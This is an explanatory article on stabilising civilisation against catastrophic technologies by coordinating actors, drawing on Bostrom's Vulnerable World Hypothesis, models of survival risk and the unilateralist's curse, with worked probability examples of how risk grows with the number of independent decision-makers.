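# Reducing the number of independent actors through coordination as a way to stabilise civilisation

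## The idea and where it comes from

Reducing the number of independent actors through coordination is a proposed way of protecting civilisation from technologies that one person, group or state could use to devastate it. It concerns who decides how a technology is used rather than what the technology can do. If many actors can each cause a catastrophe, agreements among them, joint control of the dangerous capability or a common authority might reduce the number of independent decisions that could each lead to one. The subject belongs to political theory and to macrostrategy, the study of the large-scale features of the world that most affect humanity's long-run future. Its vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

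Bostrom begins with an alternative history he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because he would have had to tell his colleagues why they should stop publishing, and scientists in other countries would have discovered the method on their own. A government could close physics departments or confiscate glass and batteries, but pieces of glass would still be everywhere, and some would reach nihilists, extortionists and people who are merely curious. In the milder version of the story, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live without electricity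 under harsh surveillance. In the worse version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, it is the hypothesis that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity has moved far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition".

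Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu, though still far short of extinction. He chose this threshold because he wants to know what would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic political change.

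The semi-anarchic default condition is his description of the present world order, and it has three features:

1. States cannot monitor and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. The world has no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems, least of all where states see vital security interests at stake.
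3. There is a large population of actors, both individuals and states, with the usual human spread of motives. Many act largely from self-interest. A few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) points out that the first two features define a civilisation mostly by what it lacks. The third describes the actors themselves, including how many there are.

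Bostrom calls the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false, given the available evidence. Nielsen contrasts it with a "friendly world hypothesis", which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its ruin nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. He treats the two as positions on a continuum and doubts that any ordinary test could decide between them, because the question concerns all the technologies that might ever exist. People can still judge one position more plausible than the other, and Nielsen thinks past surprises such as fire and nuclear weapons should make them cautious.

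The worry is much older than the paper. Bertrand Russell expressed an early version of it in a speech to the House of Lords in 1945, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to an entry on the hypothesis at LessWrong, an online forum. Russell asked whether a scientific society can continue to exist or must destroy itself. He answered that the world would have to agree on a way to abolish war, which is a form of coordination. Nielsen notes that many earlier authors discussed the idea, but knows of no in-depth analysis before Bostrom's.

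### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by how the devastation comes about, and coordination plays a different role in each case.

In a Type-1 vulnerability, such as "easy nukes", destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to cause it. The easier attacks are, the less destructive each one has to be to bring down civilisation. If a five-person team needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably escape and civilisation might well survive. If the same team with the same effort could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years. In "easy nukes", no one has to be able to destroy civilisation alone. Hundreds of people each destroy a city, and they need not coordinate or even know of one another.

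In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors with ordinary motives have a strong incentive to do something terrible. From about the mid-1960s, both Cold War superpowers could expect to be able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because missile submarines were so hard to find. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect, so whichever side struck first would come through relatively unscathed and the other would be destroyed. Each government might then attack out of fear that the other, equally afraid, would attack first, even if neither wanted the other's destruction.

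Type-2b covers many small harms that add up to devastate civilisation. In the hypothetical "worse global warming", the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it really is, so emissions lead to 15 or 20 degrees of warming. No single driver or electricity user can devastate civilisation, but each has a reason to do things that add a little to the damage, and their combined emissions are enough to devastate it.

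A Type-0 vulnerability comes from an unlucky discovery. Bostrom's clearest example is a high-energy physics experiment that unexpectedly converts ordinary matter into "strange matter" and destroys the planet. Physicists consider the chance of this negligible, but calculations can contain mistakes. Scientists predicted that the American Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked the contribution of one isotope of lithium.

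Bostrom defines a Type-0 disaster as one that comes from bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate. The key actors would have gone ahead even if they had been adequately coordinated, because they mistakenly believed that the benefits outweighed the risks. Bostrom contrasts this with a variant of the Manhattan Project in which scientists find a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and need ten more years to settle the question. The project's leaders might test the bomb anyway, for fear that Hitler would get one first. Bostrom counts the resulting accident as Type-2a, because the race pushed them into it. Coordination can therefore help prevent accidents that come from rivalry, but by definition it can't prevent Type-0 disasters. The number of actors can still matter indirectly in Type-0 cases, since a cautious first actor does little good if less cautious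 ones soon acquire the same technology.

### Four routes to stabilisation

The hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed. A world is stabilised with respect to a vulnerability, in Bostrom's terms, when it has left the semi-anarchic default condition in a way that stops that vulnerability from ending in catastrophe. He lists four possible routes:

1. restrict technological development;
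2. end the existence of a large population of actors with a wide, recognisably human spread of motives;
3. establish extremely effective preventive policing;
4. establish effective global governance.

He thinks the first has limited promise. A complete halt would require people everywhere to stop inventing, and he regards permanent stagnation as itself an existential catastrophe. He does favour slowing particularly dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković replies that Bostrom relies too heavily on the metaphor of a blind draw from an urn. He argues that researchers could map the space of possible technologies in advance and identify the black balls before anyone draws one. This would help most with dangers that can be foreseen, and Ćirković concedes that socially mediated risks may be very hard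 to predict.

The second route combines the number of actors with the spread of motives among them. One could change what the actors want while keeping their number roughly the same, or leave their motives alone and arrange for fewer of them to decide independently.

Bostrom calls the first of these options preference modification and finds it weak against Type-1 vulnerabilities. If a technology lets a single person devastate civilisation, shrinking the apocalyptic residual achieves nothing unless it shrinks to zero. Other technologies would require hundreds of attackers or more. Nobody knows in advance which sort will turn up, so Bostrom spreads his probability evenly over orders of magnitude, treating a technology that needs one attacker as about as likely as one that needs ten, a hundred or a thousand. On that assumption, he estimates that halving the residual would cut Type-1 risk by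 only 5 or 10 per cent.

Bostrom does not show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. Let *N* be the number of people in the residual, and suppose the number of attackers required is evenly spread on a logarithmic scale from one to some number above *N*. The chance that *N* people are enough is then proportional to log *N*, so halving *N* lowers the risk by the fraction log 2 / log *N*. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. At one in a million, a world of eight billion has 8,000 such people, and halving their number lowers the risk by 0.30 / 3.90, or about 8 per cent.

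Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats the residual too much like a fixed set. He proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies create a significant part of it, which he calls the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. If so, deradicalisation could shrink the residual, while intrusive surveillance could enlarge it. The mechanism is believable, but the novel provides no evidence of how large the effect is. On Bostrom's logarithmic assumption, doubling the residual would raise Type-1 risk only slightly, and halving it would lower the risk by about the same amount. Ćirković's remedy and warning therefore both matter less than they first seem to, unless the changes in the residual are very large.

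Efforts to address motives can achieve more when few people have the capability. While a new biological technique still requires expertise and a particular type of laboratory, screening job applicants at those laboratories could meaningfully reduce the risk of misuse for some years. The same holds for Type-2a, where the actors may be two superpowers or a handful of states. A "safe first strike" would be far less alarming between countries that are as friendly as Finland and Sweden.

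To illustrate Type-2b, Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a fraction *X* of their annual income but devastates civilisation if half the world's population takes it. He suspects that half of humanity would take it for an *X* of less than 1 per cent. If people became altruistic enough to raise the saving needed to tempt them from 1 to 2 per cent, that would avert disaster only if the actual saving fell between those two figures. Bostrom therefore says that changing people's motives would give very partial protection, short of re-engineering human nature worldwide.

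The other option is to use coordination to lower what Bostrom calls the "effective number of independent actors". He mentions it in one sentence, leaving discussion of such measures for later, and he neither defines the phrase nor uses it again. He turns instead to the third and fourth routes. The third is policing, backed by intensive surveillance, that could stop any individual or small group. The fourth is governance that could hold states to cooperation even where they have strong reasons to defect.

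One can fairly read those discussions as the promised treatment under other names, since both remedies rely on enforcement by others to constrain an actor's dangerous choices. But Bostrom asks what would make protection close to perfect, and says little about how the risk changes as decision-makers become somewhat fewer or somewhat less independent. In a later essay, *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), Bostrom and van der Merwe equate effective global governance with a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making entity. A singleton might be a world government, a dominant power or a very robust system of cooperation between states, and they take no position on which is best.

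Bostrom's argument gives a reason to build such institutions, and the strength of that reason depends on how probable the hypothesis is. He does not claim that the world should build them, all things considered. He names some of the dangers, such as despots whom nobody can remove and a world order with a single point of failure, but he does not weigh them, and he warns readers not to infer from his brevity that they are slight.

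### Capability, inclination and independence

The effective number of independent actors is the number of fully independent decision-makers that would produce the same risk as the actual, partly coordinated ones. It is easy to confuse with the number of actors that have a dangerous capability, or with how likely each of them is to use it.

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, about 9,745 of them in military stockpiles for potential use. Bostrom puts the 1986 peak at 70,000. Dismantling warheads doesn't reduce the number of states that can start a nuclear war unless a state gives up all of its warheads.

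Even the figure of nine depends on counting states. In a note, Bostrom reports Daniel Ellsberg's claim that for a significant part of the Cold War the authority to launch was delegated several levels down the American chain of command. Still more officers had the physical ability to launch, though not the authority. The number of people who could start a nuclear war might therefore be well above the number of governments that could.

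The risk also depends on how likely each actor is to use the capability. Bostrom observes that a handful of actors able to launch a first strike would be no great cause for alarm if only one in a million actors in that position would choose to do so. But even two are too many if fear of the other side's strike gives almost any government a reason to launch.

The remaining quantity is independence, which can change while the number of armed states stays the same. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the nine nuclear-armed states independently has a 1 per cent chance per year of deciding to start a nuclear war. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6 per cent. Now suppose that four of them bind themselves to launch only by a joint decision, and that the four together also have a 1 per cent chance per year of deciding to start a war. All nine states still have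 nuclear weapons, but the effective number of independent actors falls to six and the yearly risk to about 5.9 per cent.

The example depends heavily on the second 1 per cent, the chance that the common decision goes wrong. If all four had to consent before any launch, that decision might go wrong much less often than any one of them would alone, and the effective number, measured against the original 1 per cent, would be below six. If the most reckless of the four came to dominate the group, it could be above six, or even above nine. Bostrom's note on delegated launch authority also contains a real case of control passing to fewer people. At one point during the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, its leaders held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

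## How risk grows with the number of independent actors

The yearly risk of 8.6 per cent from nine nuclear-armed states comes from a formula that works for any number of independent actors. Suppose each of *N* actors has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and no actor's decision affects any other's. Each actor gets through the year without causing one with probability 1 − *p*. Independent probabilities multiply, so all *N* get through with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is therefore

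1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

The exponent grows in proportion to the number of years, so ten actors over a century create the same risk as a thousand actors in a single year.

As an invented example, let *p* be 0.1 per cent.

| Independent actors | Risk in one year | Risk over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 100 | 9.5% | over 99.9% |

While the total risk is small, it rises almost in proportion to *N*, so two actors create nearly twice the risk of one. The curve flattens later because the risk can't exceed 100 per cent. Halving the number of actors replaces the chance of survival with its square root. Going from ten actors to five therefore raises the chance of surviving the century from 37 to 61 per cent, but going from a hundred to fifty raises it by less than one percentage point, because it starts at only a few in a hundred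 thousand.

### Partly coordinated actors

Real actors are rarely either fully independent or fully united. If *P* is the actual yearly risk they produce together, one can find their effective number by asking what *N* would give that risk in the basic formula:

effective number = ln(1 − *P*) / ln(1 − *p*).

Suppose ten actors, each with a *p* of 0.1 per cent, decide as one in half of all years, chosen at random, and separately in the other half. The risk is 0.1 per cent in years when they decide as one and about 1 per cent in years when they decide separately. The average is 0.55 per cent, which gives an effective number of about 5.5 independent actors. The risk over a century is 42 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if they always decide separately. This is only an illustration, and nobody has measured how often any real group of ten decides as one.

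The answer also depends on how long each arrangement lasts. If a single coin toss decided whether the ten were united or divided for the whole century, the century's risk would be 36 per cent and the effective number over that period about 4.5. All the dangerous years would then fall in centuries when the ten were divided, and many of those years would add little to the risk because a catastrophe would already have happened.

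Both examples assume that the united group is just as likely to go wrong as one of its members. More generally, replacing ten separate decisions with one shared decision lowers the risk if the shared decision is less than about ten times as likely to go wrong as each separate one.

### When thousands of people are willing

The flat part of the curve matters most for Type-1 vulnerabilities, where there would be about 8,000 attackers if even one person in a million were willing. Bostrom estimates that halving this group would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. His estimate assumes that risk is proportional to log *N*, so halving the risk would require reducing *N* to its square root, from 8,000 to about 90.

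Bostrom's own illustration is even less encouraging. He considers technologies that would let an average person kill a million people, ten million, and so on up to everyone alive. His threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people. With the weakest of these technologies, 1,200 attackers could reach that threshold if each attacked different people. A group of 8,000 could therefore lose half its members and still devastate civilisation with any of these technologies. Halving the group would reduce the risk by even 5 per cent only if some of the possible technologies required more than 4,000 attackers.

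The argument applies less clearly to coordination. People who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them are unlikely to keep an agreement not to. But other people can agree to keep the capability away from them, which could shrink the group of willing and able attackers by far more than half.

In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician Sotos (2017) searched the biomedical database PubMed for articles on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. If only those 180,000 people could use some future biological weapon, and one in a million of them were willing, the chance of at least one willing person among them would be about 16 per cent. Halving the group would nearly halve the risk, to 9 per cent. If all 1.56 million authors could use the weapon,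 halving their number would lower the chance from 79 to 54 per cent. Modest reductions therefore start to matter once the expected number of willing people is around one or lower, provided that experts are about as likely to be willing as anyone else.

Bostrom's argument is even weaker against coordination among a few states. In a Type-2a vulnerability, a single attack may be enough to devastate civilisation, and nobody knows whether any of the states will attack. If each has a small, independent chance of attacking in a given year, reducing the number of effective actors from eight to four nearly halves the yearly risk.

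### Sotos's model of survival

Sotos counted authors as part of a model of how long technological civilisations last. The model uses the basic formula, where *N* is the number of people, groups or states that control a means of ending civilisation. Actors count only if they can both obtain the weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. *p* is the yearly chance that each actor triggers it for any reason, including malice, mental illness and poor safety design. Sotos assumes that *N* and *p* stay constant, that all actors have the same *p* and decide independently, and that the first use always succeeds. In the model, a civilisation ends when it can no longer communicate with other stars.

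The chance of surviving *y* years is (1 − *p*) raised to the power *Ny*. This chance falls to one half after about 0.7/(*Np*) years, so having ten times as many actors cuts the median survival time to a tenth.

Sotos puts *N* at about two currently, counting only the leaders of the United States and Russia. A median of at least 1,000 years then requires a *p* of at most 0.035 per cent a year. He thinks a few advances in biotechnology could quickly raise *N* to 10,000. If each of those actors had a *p* of one in ten million, the median would be about 700 years, but the chance of catastrophe would reach 1 per cent within the first ten years.

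Sotos also imagines hospitals where perhaps a million people routinely engineer viruses to treat patients. If those viruses were highly contagious, and people refused vaccination because it would rule out later cancer treatment, *N* might reach a million. Keeping the risk over ten years to 1 per cent would then require a *p* below one in a billion, and he suspects that human nature may make this impossible.

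These results hold *N* constant. If *N* grows by 1 per cent a year, a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 190. But Sotos assumes that every attack succeeds, which may underestimate survival time. His author count is also a rough guide to *N*, since publishing on genetic techniques requires far less capability than making and releasing a pandemic weapon. Sotos says that the number of people now engineering artificial organisms is certainly far smaller than his author count.

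The choice of endpoint also matters. Sotos describes a 2013 model by Cooper in which a population of ten billion grows by 2 per cent a year, and each person has a one in ten million chance per year of releasing a biological agent that kills about half the population. Extinction, which Cooper defined as fewer than 4,000 survivors, took 8,000 years on average. On those figures, though, one would expect about a thousand attacks in the first year, and a single typical attack would pass Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Humanity presumably lasts so long in the model because each attack also kills potential attackers.

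### Unequal actors

Sotos gives every actor the same *p*, although real actors differ widely. When the probabilities are small, the yearly risk is roughly their sum, so an actor ten times as dangerous as the average adds as much risk as ten average ones. If nine actors each have a *p* of 0.01 per cent and a tenth has a *p* of 0.91 per cent, their combined risk is about 1 per cent a year. Uniting the nine safer actors so that they decide as one would reduce it only to 0.92 per cent. An agreement that completely restrained only the tenth would reduce it to 0.09 per cent.

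The most dangerous actors may be the few powerful ones. *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) describes Sandberg and Nelson's 2020 model of biological attacks. In the model, an attacker has to complete a chain of steps, such as finding a method, testing it, evading capture and scaling it up, and each step is harder for an attacker with fewer resources. Sandberg and Nelson conclude that powerful actors are more likely to complete the chain, even though weaker malicious actors are more numerous.

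This can happen because the chances of success at each step multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that a well-funded institution has a 50 per cent chance at each of four steps and a lone attacker has 5 per cent. The institution then has about a 6 per cent chance of completing all four, and the individual has about 6 in a million, so one institution that tries is as dangerous as 10,000 individuals who try. If technology doubles the individual's chance at every step, the ratio falls to 625. Sandberg and Nelson accept that their conclusion could change if the steps become much easier.

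The number of actors in a Type-2b vulnerability also depends on whom we count. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, but FJehn reports that the United States, China and the 27 countries of the European Union account for more than half of cumulative global emissions. An agreement among just those three could limit much of the damage, as long as each government can control emissions at home.

### Correlated decisions

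Actors' decisions can be correlated even if nobody has coordinated them. Ten governments might all panic in the same crises and stay calm the rest of the time. If one government's attack is enough to cause a catastrophe, and each still has a *p* of 0.1 per cent, their effective number is one. A low effective number therefore does not prove that the actors have an agreement, or that they could keep one under pressure.

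*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), a study of covert attempts by states to build nuclear weapons, assumes that successful attempts occur independently at a given rate. If *R* successful attempts are expected in a decade, the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻ᴿ, which is what the basic formula becomes when there are many actors with small probabilities. An expected 0.4 successful attempts gives a chance of 33 per cent. The study acknowledges that real decisions to acquire nuclear weapons are not independent, but uses the assumption because it is standard and easy to work with.

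If the attempts come in clusters, the formula overstates the chance of at least one for any given *R*. Ten attempts in one decade and none in the next 24 also average 0.4 per decade, but only one decade in 25 has any. But clustering may also raise *R* if one state's attempt gives its neighbours a reason to follow. Bostrom expects a similar effect among individuals in "easy nukes", because after the first attack everyone would know it was possible. Such imitation increases *p* for everyone else.

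The effect of correlation reverses when devastation takes several attacks. Ćirković thinks that even Type-1 vulnerabilities probably require some minimum number of actors and coordination among them. Suppose that at least three of ten actors must attack in the same year to cause devastation, and each attacks with a probability of 1 per cent. If they decide independently, the yearly risk is about 0.01 per cent. If all ten always act together, it is 1 per cent, nearly 90 times as high. Making separate actors decide as one is then dangerous unless it also makes them much less likely to attack. In the case of "worse global warming", coordination likewise helps only if it reduces the share of people who take the harmful action.

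### When the number of actors changes their behaviour

*p* often depends on *N*, so treating it as fixed while *N* changes is a simplification. One reason is rivalry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that compete to develop advanced AI, where a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the stakes of all. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its systems more capable, and it gains by getting ahead of the others.

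In the main version of the model, Gan divides a fixed total hazard among the companies, so adding more of them would not change the risk if they all kept to the same speed. But the risk rises from 53 per cent with two companies to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five, because companies with more rivals devote more of their computing power to this research. The share rises from 11 per cent to 50 per cent and then to 95 per cent, the most the model permits.

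Gan also considers a version in which each company adds a fixed hazard of its own. Research can then slow as more companies join, so *p* may fall as *N* rises. In the cases Gan calculated, which covered one to five companies, total risk still increased with each added company.

Three companies under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would face a risk of about 6 per cent. If one treats this as the risk from a single decision-maker over the whole period, the formula gives an effective number of about 23 for the same three companies when they compete. The effective number can be far higher than the actual number of actors because competition changes what each of them does. Gan presents the figures as an illustrative scenario. The 75 per cent risk for three companies is an input that Gan took from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model is not independent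 evidence for it.

More actors can also make coordination harder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the spread of AI systems that can assist with AI research enables more actors to develop frontier AI, which makes a coordinated pause more difficult. The effective number of actors could then grow faster than the actual number. In the earlier illustration, ten actors who decided as one 50% of the time had an effective number of 5.5. If there were twenty actors and they decided as one only 25% of the time, the effective number would nearly triple, to about 15.

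### How little anyone knows about *p*

No one has good data on *p*. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but about 80 years without nuclear use is weak evidence about the chance of something that may be rare. If the yearly chance had been a constant 3.7 per cent, the world would have had a 5 per cent chance of getting through those years without nuclear use. At that rate, nuclear use in the next century would be almost certain. The record is also compatible with a risk close to zero.

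Evidence about individuals and small groups is no better. FJehn reports that Kallenborn and Ackerman searched the literature in 2023 for groups with both the will and the means to destroy humanity, and found none. Even the will is hard to establish. Bostrom cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin gas in 1995, as a group that sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. But according to FJehn, the scholar Juergensmeyer interviewed members and concluded that they did not want to annihilate humanity, but expected to survive an apocalypse caused by others and then hold power in Japan. Such a group could still kill a great many people, but its apocalyptic language is weak evidence of how many people would destroy civilisation if they could. Bostrom's figure of one in a million is a plausible guess.

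Uncertainty about *p* lowers the estimated risk if all the actors share one unknown *p*. Suppose ten actors share a *p* that is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18 per cent. The average is 0.1 per cent, but the century's risk is 51 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if *p* were known to be 0.1 per cent, because the low value improves the chance of survival by more than the high value reduces it. Sotos says that any spread around an average *p* would make survival less likely than in his model. That is true if the spread consists of known differences between actors, though the effect is tiny when all the probabilities are small.

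Uncertainty about *p* probably spans several orders of magnitude. One way to model this, borrowed from Bostrom, is to treat every order of magnitude between one in a million and one in ten per year as equally likely. Averaged over that range, the risk over a century is 45 per cent with ten independent actors and 25 per cent with one. Complete coordination therefore lowers the risk by 20 percentage points, compared with 54 when *p* was known to be 0.1 per cent. But partial coordination among a large number of actors helps more than before, because each halving now lowers the century's risk by about six points, whether it takes the effective number from two to one or from a hundred to fifty.

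## Well-meaning actors who disagree

An actor can cause a catastrophe through honest misjudgement as well as through malice or fear. Such mistakes become more likely as the number of actors grows, even if all of them want what is best for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the "unilateralist's curse". When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, someone takes it more often than is good for all, because the decision depends on whoever judges the step most favourably.

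One of their examples is geoengineering. Suppose any of the twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the Earth by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen conclude that the harm would outweigh the benefit, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, and the whole planet cools by almost 1 degree. In a real case, the Australian grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits from England in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

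Knowledge of nuclear weapons has spread in a similar way. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how to make a hydrogen bomb, and all four kept the method secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. They knew this might help other countries build the bomb, but thought the benefits were greater. Bostrom and his co-authors say it is perhaps too soon to judge whether the magazine's staff were right.

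Coordination could have prevented accidents caused by the unilateralist's curse, though not Bostrom's Type-0 disasters. In cases of the curse, most of the actors thought a step was too risky and would have outvoted the one who took it.

### How honest errors add up

In the model, *N* actors each consider taking the same step. Its true value for the common good, *V\**, is the same whoever takes it. Nobody knows *V\**, so each actor forms an estimate equal to *V\** plus a random error. The errors are independent and average zero. Each actor takes the step if its own estimate is positive, so the step happens if even one estimate is positive.

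Bostrom and colleagues draw the errors from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A step with a true value of −1 is harmful by about the size of a typical error. An actor mistakes the step for a good one if the actor's error is greater than +1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. For N independent actors, the chance that at least one wrongly takes the step is 1 − 0.84ᴺ. This is 29 per cent with two actors, 50 per cent with four, 58 per cent with five and 82 per cent with ten.

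Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The average of the estimates tends to be close to the truth, but the highest one tends to be too high, and more so in larger groups. The same problem occurs in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much. Economists call this the winner's curse.

The size of the curse depends heavily on how bad the step is compared with the actors' uncertainty. If the true value is −3, a single actor misjudges it about 0.13 per cent of the time. The risk that at least one of five actors does so is only 0.7 per cent, so a handful of careful governments would rarely take such a step by mistake. But with a thousand actors, the risk is 74 per cent. These figures assume normally distributed errors, and large misjudgements may be more common in reality.

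### How should five actors decide?

Five actors could merge their decisions by letting one of them decide for all, taking a majority vote, requiring everyone's consent, or pooling their evidence and acting on the average of their estimates. The table compares the error rates on a harmful step with a true value of −1 and a good step with a true value of +1.

| Rule | Takes the harmful step | Misses the good step |
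|---|---|---|
| Any one can act | 58% | 0.01% |
| One designated actor decides | 16% | 16% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 3% |
| All five must consent | 0.01% | 58% |
| Act on the average estimate | 1% | 1% |

Letting one actor decide removes the curse but leaves the group exposed to that actor's mistakes. A majority vote does better because at least three of the five have to make the same mistake. Its 3 per cent risk corresponds to an effective number of about 0.2 independent actors, compared with 1 when a single actor decides. Averaging the estimates does better still because, unlike a vote, it counts how strongly each actor favours or opposes the step.

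Requiring unanimity almost never lets the harmful step through, but it blocks the good one 58 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call blocking a good step "spoiling". It is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, because when each actor holds a veto, the decision depends on the lowest estimate rather than the highest. They illustrate it with the Norse myth of Baldr, a god whom the underworld would release only if everything in the world wept for him, and who stayed there because one giantess refused.

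The United Nations Security Council has five permanent members, each with a veto over any resolution that isn't procedural. Some vetoes serve the national interest, but others may come from honest disagreement about what would do the most good. The United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution condemning Israeli settlements by arguing that the resolution would hinder peace talks.

Whether a veto makes civilisation safer depends on what the actors can veto. If five states must all agree before anyone releases aerosols into the stratosphere, a harmful release is very unlikely. If all five must ratify a treaty that would protect against a dangerous technology, the treaty will often fail even if each is trying to do what is best for the world.

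A group can also require more than a simple majority but less than unanimity. If four of the five must consent, the group takes the harmful step 0.3 per cent of the time and blocks the good one 18 per cent of the time. Suppose harmful and good steps come up equally often, and the actors' judgements are as reliable as before, but taking a harmful step is *k* times as bad as missing a good one. A simple majority is then best if *k* is below about 5, four out of five if *k* is between about 5 and 150, and unanimity if *k* is higher. Steps that could devastate civilisation might well fall in the last range, but most decisions governments face do not.

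Stricter rules also make agreement harder to reach. In *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weighed the effort of reaching a decision against the harm it does to those who oppose it. Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) tested a model based on the book in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, letting groups in a laboratory choose their own voting rules.

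The figures for merged decisions also depend on the five actors making independent errors. Governments that all rely on the same scientific report will tend to be wrong together. If half the variance of each error is common to all five, the risk when any one actor can act alone falls from 58 to 41 per cent, but the risk under majority vote rises from 3 to 11 per cent. If all five make exactly the same error, the risk is 16 per cent under every rule in the table.

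### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people acting for the common good should become less likely to act alone, or to block a step alone, until the group no longer has a bias either way. They describe three ways of doing this.

The actors can share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. This could bring the group close to the bottom row of the table, but the actors may not know who the others are, and deliberation takes time. The actors may also disagree about whether to share the information at all. If scientists accidentally made an airborne form of HIV, they could not ask every other expert whether to publish the discovery, because asking would reveal it. Even well-informed people may disagree after a long discussion.

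An actor who can't consult the others can still adjust its own judgement. Its decision only makes a difference if everyone else has decided against acting, so it can ask what the step would probably be worth if its own estimate were the highest in the group. If any one actor can veto the step, it should instead assume that its estimate is the lowest.

To show how much caution this requires, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the true values of possible steps are themselves normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each actor goes ahead only if its estimate is above a threshold *T*. The best *T* is the one that maximises the expected value of what the group does, which Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, write as

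∫ *V* *P*(*V*) [1 − (1 − *F*(*V* − *T*))ᴺ] d*V*.

Here *P*(*V*) is how likely a step is to have value *V*, *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, and the term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the *N* actors goes ahead. The best threshold is zero for a single actor, 0.54 for two and 1 for four.

With two actors, for example, if one estimates a value of 0.54, the expected true value based on that estimate alone is about 0.27, because half of a typical high estimate is error. If that actor then learns that the other's estimate was below 0.54, the expected value falls to zero, so the first actor should be indifferent between taking the step and not taking it. Among four actors, a threshold of 1 lowers the risk of taking a step worth −1 from 50 to 9 per cent, but the group then misses a step worth +1 about 6 per cent of the time, which it almost never did before.

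To use this method, people must know roughly how many others could act, how reliable everyone's estimates are, and that the others are using the same method. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that it would usually be feasible.

The remaining option is for actors to follow the group's decision even when they still disagree with it. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards acting. A better rule is to follow existing laws and institutions that discourage acting alone. If no suitable institution exists, the actors can create one. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for the research.

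People can also hold a majority vote and follow the result. If they can't communicate, each can guess how the vote would go and act on that guess. This helps even if the guesses are poor, as long as the most optimistic people realise they are unusually optimistic.

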